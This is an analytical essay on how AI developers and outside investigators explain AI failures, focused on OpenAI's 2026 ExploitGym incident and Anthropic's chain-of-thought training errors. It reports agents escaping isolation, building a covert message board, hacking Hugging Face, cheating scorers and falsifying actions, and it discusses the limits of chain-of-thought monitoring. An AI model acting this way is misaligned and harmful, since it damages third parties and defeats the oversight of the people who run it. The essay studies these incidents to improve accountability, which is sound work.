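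Later studies disagree about whether investors reward such admissions. Chance, Cicon and Ferris identified 150 announcements of poor performance between 1993 and 2009, in work summarised in *Honesty can keep companies' stock prices up during hard times* (2015). Slightly more than two-thirds blamed outside forces. Share prices stopped falling at companies that accepted the blame, provided they also explained how they would fix the problem. However, Chen studied 50,434 calls for *Internal and External Attributions by Managers in Earnings Conference Calls* (2012) and found that investors reacted negatively to internal explanations. Chen inferred the type of explanation from how often executives used words such as "we" and "they", a method that matched human judgment 74% of the time in a small sample. The result also covers internal explanations in general, whereas Lee and her colleagues studied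 bad news.

### What if the company says it has no control?

None of those studies separates owning a problem from being able to fix it, and the incentive argument depends on that difference. Chen, Han and Tan, in *Investor Reactions to Management Earnings Guidance Attributions*, tested it directly. They asked 202 people recruited online to read about a company that expected disappointing earnings. Some read that the main reason was the company's own marketing, and others that it was a competitor's. The company then stated that the future success of that marketing was either "under" or "beyond" its influence. Participants estimated the company's earnings per share for the full year:

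| Main cause given | "Under our influence" | "Beyond our influence" |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own marketing | $0.780 | $0.739 |
| A competitor's marketing | $0.754 | $0.745 |

Taking responsibility for the problem helped only when the company also claimed to control it. The top-row difference is about 5%, and it comes from one sentence that participants could not check. The statistical evidence is not strong. The difference has a one-tailed p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the predicted direction about 3% of the time. Estimates for the next quarter showed no significant effect.

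An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, with 119 finance students, found that when a company blamed itself and said nothing about control, the students still rated the cause as more controllable than an outside one. The researchers suggest that managers may therefore prefer to give an internal cause and leave out that they can't control the outcome. If an AI company named the reward signal as the cause and omitted that it doesn't know what the model learned from it, readers could likewise assume that the company can control the problem.

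These participants were estimating profits, and a person deciding whether to trust a chatbot might react differently. A business customer could prefer a supplier that admits what it doesn't know. No one seems to have run a similar experiment with AI postmortems, although it would be inexpensive. Researchers could give readers two versions of the flattery postmortem, identical except that one says OpenAI had not examined what the model learned, and ask whether they would still use ChatGPT.

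### What an admission can cost

A company that names its own design choice also tells a court or regulator which decision to examine. Ferris lists fear of litigation among the reasons companies blame outside forces, along with arrogance, pride and an inability to see their own shortcomings. This fear has become more concrete for AI developers. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) reports that Alabama opened an investigation after the 2026 break-ins. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reports an Australian parliamentary inquiry and warns that both developers and deployers of such AI agents could be liable.

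The explanation that best protects a company legally can depend on what it is accused of. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow that the crime of hacking depends on having "knowingly" hacked a website. A developer accused of that crime would want to say that nobody intended what the model did. This defense would help less against an accusation of carelessness, because a model's unpredictability is a reason to test it behind stronger barriers. Saying "we configured the barrier wrongly" also helps against the charge of intent, but it comes close to admitting carelessness. Montel wants strict liability for losses that an unconstrained agent causes. Under such a rule, a company would owe the money whichever cause it named, so it would have less legal reason to prefer one explanation.

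Some admissions are hard to explain as image management. OpenAI wrote that it had released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' misgivings. In autumn 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". She was describing how the model tends to behave, and OpenAI neither blamed this on a setting nor claimed to have fixed it. Cancelling also meant losing a product launch, which a reassuring explanation is supposed to prevent.

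A developer that cannot claim to have fixed a problem can still describe it in a flattering way by saying that its competitors have it too. OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that keeping capable systems aligned is a challenge "the whole field will need to address". This may well be true, but psychologists have long argued that people are less likely to hold someone responsible for a failure when everyone else fails at the same task.

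### Do outsiders name different causes?

If companies blame causes they can control to protect themselves, we would expect writers with nothing to protect to blame something else. Redwood Research, a safety research group, has criticised Anthropic over a training mistake, so its account can be compared with Anthropic's.

Developers often try to keep a model's chain of thought hidden from the reward function. If the reward depends on the reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent, and investigators can no longer rely on it to reveal bad intentions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate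 error had also affected under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples.

Anthropic disclosed these mistakes as technical errors. Redwood blames the company's processes, arguing that Anthropic should have changed how it worked after the first mistake. The Redwood critic guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this fault. He estimates that noticing the problem in the earlier models should have taken a few hours, and setting up a fairly reliable process for catching it a couple of person-weeks.

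One check he suggests is to read 100 random samples of what the reward function receives. If 8% of samples contain the chain of thought, the chance that none of the 100 contains it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would miss the smaller error at least 99% of the time. Another check is to rewrite only the chain of thought and see whether the score changes. This would show directly whether the reasoning affects the reward, and a computer could run it on many samples.

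Redwood's explanation is more embarrassing than "technical error" and takes more work to act on, since correcting a line of code doesn't repair a process. But a process is still something the company can control. Redwood is an outsider that set out to criticise the company, yet it traced the failure further back into the organisation rather than deeper into the model.

He currently guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that these accidents are not the main reason. The models may not distinguish sharply between private reasoning and the final answer, so training that rewards polished answers could also change how they reason. If so, Anthropic could fix both technical errors and still have models that leave out much of their reasoning. He offers no measurement for this, and his explanation concerns how the models tend to behave, not what they represent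 internally. Still, it shows how an accurate account of an error can draw attention away from a larger cause of the same problem.

Redwood criticises Anthropic but also thanks it for the transparency that made the criticism possible, and says the incidents don't represent the company's safety work more broadly.

Other outsiders, who don't sell the models, also blame controllable levers, and none of them names a learned representation. The computer scientist Justin Cappos, in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, attributes the Hugging Face hack to training and to competitive pressure, which gives companies little reason to adopt safety controls if their competitors don't. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Cools and the *Irish Times* columnist blame human decisions about safeguards.

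This counts against the incentive argument, but less than it may seem. Most outsiders don't have the weights, so they could not have identified a representation as the cause even if they had wanted to. The best test would be an investigation by someone with full access to a model and no stake in its reputation, but even the outside groups that OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face incident worked under restrictions.

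### What the same companies publish elsewhere

Developers have their models' weights, so their research offers another comparison. If a company avoids discussing model internals because the subject is bad for business, we would expect it to avoid the subject everywhere, including in its research.

| Postmortem | Cause given | The company's work on internals at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on flattery, May 2025 | Reward signals and a missing test | A "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, published in June 2025 |
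| Anthropic on Claude's degraded answers, September 2025 | Serving bugs | Features for suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the same month |
| OpenAI on goblins, April 2026 | A reward signal | Features that make a model validate users' beliefs, published the year before |
| Anthropic on Claude Code, April 2026 | Three product changes | Features active during Claude Mythos Preview's misconduct, published that spring |

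The two Anthropic postmortems are weak evidence on this question, because looking inside Claude would not have explained a serving bug. OpenAI's are better evidence, since its researchers were studying harmful traits inside GPT-4o at about the time the company explained the model's flattery.

But the companies do discuss model internals publicly. Anthropic published findings about Sonnet 4.5 that cast doubt on some of the model's good test results. A company that wanted customers to think only of bugs and settings would have little reason to publish them.

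A defender of the incentive argument could reply that it matters where the findings appear. System cards and research papers mostly reach specialists, while journalists and ordinary users read postmortems. Much of the research also concerns models that the researchers had damaged on purpose, or early versions that the public never used, so it implies less about the product on sale. This reply explains the pattern fairly well, but it accounts less well for Anthropic's report on the 2026 break-ins, which discussed the activations of a model that had attacked a real target.

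Another, more ordinary explanation for the gap is that the people who restore a service and the people who study features probably work on different teams with different deadlines. OpenAI took only about a week to explain the flattery, but by the time it explained the goblins, it had been investigating for months and had published a suitable method. Haste is therefore less likely to explain the lack of an internal finding about the goblins, though few companies would assign interpretability researchers to a harmless verbal habit.

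### Which parts of the pattern do incentives explain?

Incentives probably have the most influence on which lever a company names. Anthropic's "technical error" and Redwood's "inadequate processes" describe the same events, but Anthropic's version is easier to admit. Similarly, in the flattery case, a missing test is a less damaging explanation than the one in The Decoder's summary of the reporting, that management decided to put engagement first. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, but the change reached the public only because somebody got around the company's review process. The companies in the flattery and Grok cases later announced better checks, indirectly acknowledging the more embarrassing cause.

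Incentives can also affect tone. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the two companies' reports put much of the blame on "minor operational mistakes" and on tasks that were too hard. The word "minor" is ITPro's, but calling a failure an operational mistake makes it sound minor, even when it leads to a break-in at another company.

The evidence on how confident companies sound is less clear. Under the incentive argument, a company should sound most certain when the public is most worried. But OpenAI called its account of the flattery an "early assessment", although users were alarmed and the behaviour could do harm. It wrote more confidently of a "root cause" for the goblins, which mostly amused people. It had better evidence about the goblins, so its confidence roughly followed the evidence.

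Company incentives don't explain well why *nobody* names a model's internal representations as a cause of failure. Independent engineers, academics and hostile columnists leave them out too. Similarly, Swedish hospital investigators had no product to sell, yet they stopped at causes close to patient care. Companies also don't need a motive to blame something they control when it caused the failure, as with Claude's serving bugs.

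Self-interest could explain why a developer that blames a reward signal doesn't add that it hasn't examined what the model learned from that reward. The developer may be right about the reward signal, and may have had no practical way to look further before it published, but it could still disclose that gap. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a company that accepted responsibility for its problem but said the outcome was beyond its influence did no better than one that blamed a competitor. If customers react the same way here, a developer that disclosed the gap would lose the credit it had earned for honesty.

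## What did investigators name when AI agents broke into other companies' systems?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders study its records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the third came from Redwood Research. OpenAI and the outsiders published separate reports on August 26, so readers can compare a developer's explanation with an outside one based on much of the same evidence. Both reports attribute the break-in to tendencies of the models as well as levers, and neither presents any analysis of activations. Anthropic did examine activations after break-ins by its own models, and it named a tendency that it could not trace to any single cause in training.

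### The break-in

OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. Starting on July 8, agents got around both restrictions and exchanged messages through a shared internal service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran code on the company's servers and copied private data between July 11 and 13. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July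 16, and OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents were responsible.

### Levers and dispositions in OpenAI's account

OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It also describes cheating that earned rewards in training, weak containment, and warnings that did not lead staff to stop the tests.

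| Cause | OpenAI's evidence | Lever or disposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from these | Lever |
| Persistence | Agents rarely gave up, and joined the board more often when they could reason for longer | Disposition, though OpenAI set the reasoning limit |
| Contact between agents | Serious unauthorised sharing rose during training | Disposition, with a shared service as the lever |
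| Cheating | It earned rewards in training and became more common | Disposition, traced to rewards |
| Weak containment | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a service they could reach | Lever |
| Missed warnings | Staff noticed related activity in May, June and early July | Lever |

If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. The agents therefore discussed at most about 213 tasks, of which at most about 15 were among the 700 that some model had solved.

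But an agent with a hopeless task also keeps working for longer, which gives it more time to find the board. When OpenAI ran agents with different reasoning limits, those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join, so the extra time probably matters. OpenAI could measure how much the impossible tasks add by keeping the same limits and removing the 198 unsolved tasks, but it reports no such experiment.

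The count of 198 may also be too low. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the flaw the agent is told to use. Yet models gave correct answers to 78% of the tasks. They may have reached some of those answers by a forbidden route, since OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its answer.

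OpenAI reviewed the training for cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it, and earned a reward. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time, although the website gave it no way to set one. It took control of the machine it was using, changed the time, and earned a reward. OpenAI found that both this general kind of cheating and probing for prohibited tools had increased during training that contributed to the research model.

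Faulty tasks and rewards are both levers that developers can control. The agents apparently learned from them a disposition to look for another way when the permitted one fails. OpenAI promises to make its reward signals better at catching such behaviour, but it notes that users often want an agent to find a shortcut, so it is hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones. OpenAI does not report a training run without the faulty tasks, which would show how much they contributed.

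The explanation for contact between agents is more tentative. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool, and it believes this led some of them to look for partners when the tool was missing. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, which hid a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents.

### A repair that lasted about a day

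OpenAI had investigated these agents once before the attack. On June 27, a monitoring tool warned of suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the shared service as a message board, and the engineers on call advised that the test could continue. On July 4, the agents' traffic brought the service down. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used.

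OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, in the time zone both reports use, agents reached the internet by another route. Later that day they built a new message board.

The responders had found a real cause, and their repair seems to have closed that route. Like Rasmussen's investigators, they stopped at a familiar kind of fault that they knew how to fix. But the tests still contained impossible tasks, and the agents still tended to look for ways around restrictions. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the message board at the time.

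The agents may also have rebuilt the message board because of what the model learned in training. OpenAI mentions that the research model went through training while the earlier board and internet access existed. Deleting the messages from a server would not undo anything the model had learned from using them. OpenAI does not show that this training caused the board's return. It could test this by giving the same tasks on the rebuilt service to a copy of the model saved before the first board appeared in May. If that copy built a board just as quickly, the earlier experience would have made little difference.

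### How much would a different prompt have prevented?

After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its baseline when the model ran with the system prompt and harness of a released product. A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. (OpenAI names ChatGPT's harness in one passage and Codex's in another.)

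This is good evidence that settings matter, because the weights presumably stayed the same. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result does not show which change caused the reduction. OpenAI also gives no absolute rates, and the phrase "can drop" suggests that the reduction was not always so large.

Even a hundredfold reduction per agent might not make an incident a hundred times less likely. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others through the board. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 agents each independently have a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a message board. At least one almost certainly would. If the chance falls to 1 in 100,000 per agent, there is still an 18% chance that at least one starts a board.

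The disposition also stays in the model when developers run it with a different prompt, as they do in training and when they test its full ability. OpenAI's products had these protections in July, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not.

### What did the agents want?

OpenAI classifies the attack as reward hacking and says the agents looked for solutions online and tried to steal them from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

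Their evidence comes from more than 70,000 messages and files they identified on the message board, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out the expected answers. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. The attack grew out of a search for ways to cheat this check. OpenAI had never switched the check on, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had.

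If this reading is right, keeping the answer keys off Hugging Face would probably not have prevented the attack. Developers might do better to remove impossible tasks or reward agents for reporting that a task cannot be done.

The two readings overlap more than they appear to in the summaries. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine 100 of the attackers that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 were also looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

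Reward hacking also doesn't account for some of what the agents did for one another. Several took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so they could gather information for the others, which means they were not just pursuing their own reward. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration might explain this helpfulness, but the terms of their inquiry did not let them investigate that possibility.

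The agents often recognized in writing that the attack was outside their task. One admitted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In all the transcripts, the researchers found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent tried. The agents were strongly disposed to join, and over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part. But this disposition did not determine what every agent did, since at least one decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it.

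### How far can investigators trust a chain of thought?

Most of what is known about these motives comes from the agents' chains of thought, a middle layer between behaviour and internals. An action log can show that an agent attacked a server, and the agent may have written in its chain of thought what it hoped to find there. Its activations might show what it was representing when it decided to attack, whether or not it wrote that down.

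Chains of thought are far easier to read than activations, but a model may omit something that influenced its decision or justify something it would have done anyway. The agent that mentioned its peers may have continued because of them, or it might have continued regardless.

An investigator could test this without interpretability by restarting the model just before the decision, removing the other agents' messages, and counting how often it still attacked. If the rate hardly changed, the stated reason made little difference. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the research model because OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn it from use. OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either.

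These agents may have been fairly candid, since they wrote openly about how to deceive the scorer and seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the models had little incentive to make them look innocent. But a model can be open about its plan to cheat and still leave out part of what led it to cheat.

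The investigators also struggled with the amount of text. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and once failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule that out.

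Some records were also unreliable, because agents had falsified actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and they found no agent trying to falsify its chain of thought. Still, the falsified actions could have misled an investigator who relied only on the record of actions, in places where the agent's written reasoning revealed the falsification.

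OpenAI also relies on chains of thought for its evidence that cheating increased during training, although it reviewed actions and final answers too. If the model had only become more explicit about its plans, OpenAI would have found more cheating even if the true rate had stayed the same. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read chains of thought during training and testing, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after learning what these agents had written, and it will work less well on a model that writes less about its intentions.

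### Anthropic's two diagnoses

Anthropic had already trusted a chain of thought too much. Its models had broken into real systems during security exercises, and in their written reasoning they described those systems as part of a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. On that account, someone had misconfigured the exercises, and the mistake had fooled the models.

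By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards believing the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It now described two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

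On either diagnosis, somebody misconfigured the exercises, but the fix differs. If the model was only fooled, Anthropic could correct the configuration and clearly warn the model whenever a target is real. But if the model tends to explain away unwelcome evidence, it might dismiss the warning too.

Anthropic then searched Claude Mythos 5's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause. It found that such reasoning had decreased across successive released models, and suggested that newer training environments caused the decrease. It offered some evidence for this, but the models presumably differ in other ways too. Its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe.

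Anthropic first named a controllable lever as the cause, then moved towards naming a disposition as it learned more. It had also examined Mythos 5's activations, but the results were inconclusive. It said publicly that it could describe the tendency but not fully explain it. Based on the usual pattern in AI postmortems, we would have expected it to stop in July, when it had a cause it could fix.

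### What METR asked to examine

METR had called for deeper investigations before its staff went to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and thoroughly investigate the worst ones, with outsiders leading or reviewing the work. Investigators would ask which "motives" drove the behaviour, whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning had strengthened it, and whether the planned fixes would address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

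On July 29, 18 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, its staff had their first chance to try something like this:

| What METR asked for | What Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts or the environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
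| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ablations that remove part of the training data | None reported |

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated contained about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. Wijk and colleagues say each return visit substantially changed their understanding.

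The terms also limited which causes the researchers could name. Their seven questions covered the models, prompts, events, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and whether the nature of the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for that last question, which concerns a controllable lever. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards and its planned remedies. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from chains of thought and removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model. The researchers state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

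Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they were wary of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders. These concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A critic could reasonably hesitate to call the inquiry independent, but the investigators contradicted OpenAI on what the agents wanted, which they would have had little reason to do if they were merely being compliant.

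METR's earlier work casts some doubt on OpenAI's description of the incident as a rare combination of events. A May 2026 METR report documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, these included escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide what the agents had done. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents performed. This combination may well have been rare, but agents had shown similar tendencies before.

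### Why did nobody blame a representation?

Lack of access explains part of the gap. Locking away the research model was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could compute the model's activations during the inquiry. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so a later investigator might still compute them. Access was not the obstacle for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI could have run Sol on its own transcripts and compared the agents that joined the attack with any that declined.

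The limits of interpretability probably discouraged such work too. The investigators already had more text than they could read, and each token corresponds to thousands of numbers in the activations. They would have had to choose a few moments to examine, such as when an agent wrote that the attack was outside its task and then continued. Anthropic's inconclusive results with Mythos 5 suggest that even careful analysis might not have settled what the agents believed or wanted.

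Company interests explain this case less well. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the public that their models had misbehaved, not just that someone had left a security gap, and OpenAI admitted that its training had rewarded cheating. OpenAI did control the scope and the redactions, which kept outsiders away from the training, where its decisions might have looked worst. But training is also a controllable lever, so outsiders would still have been blaming a lever if they had been free to blame the training. METR's description of a full investigation included questions about motives and rounds of training, and The Decoder's account of the proposal does not mention activations.

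The case gives mixed support to the view that levers are the real causes. A production prompt and harness greatly reduced the attacks in tests, so those settings made a difference. But the July repair removed a real fault without changing what the agents were inclined to do, and they found another route almost immediately. The responders had good practical reasons to stop at the fault they could fix that week, but they also needed to ask why the agents had been looking for one.

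### Did the later fixes work?

In its August report, OpenAI promised stronger isolation, more monitoring, faster responses and changes to training. The planned training changes include reward signals that discourage unsafe behaviour and clear thresholds for intervening when a model begins to misbehave. Unlike the July repair, these measures address both the barriers around the models and the models' dispositions.

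The effects of these measures are likely to appear at different speeds. A company can disconnect a server in an afternoon, but it has to train and test a model to find out whether a disposition has changed. GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled that autumn, still had trouble staying within its authorisation. Some of its training may have preceded the August plan, so it isn't a fair test of every new measure. But it suggests that OpenAI got better at catching the tendency before learning how to remove it.
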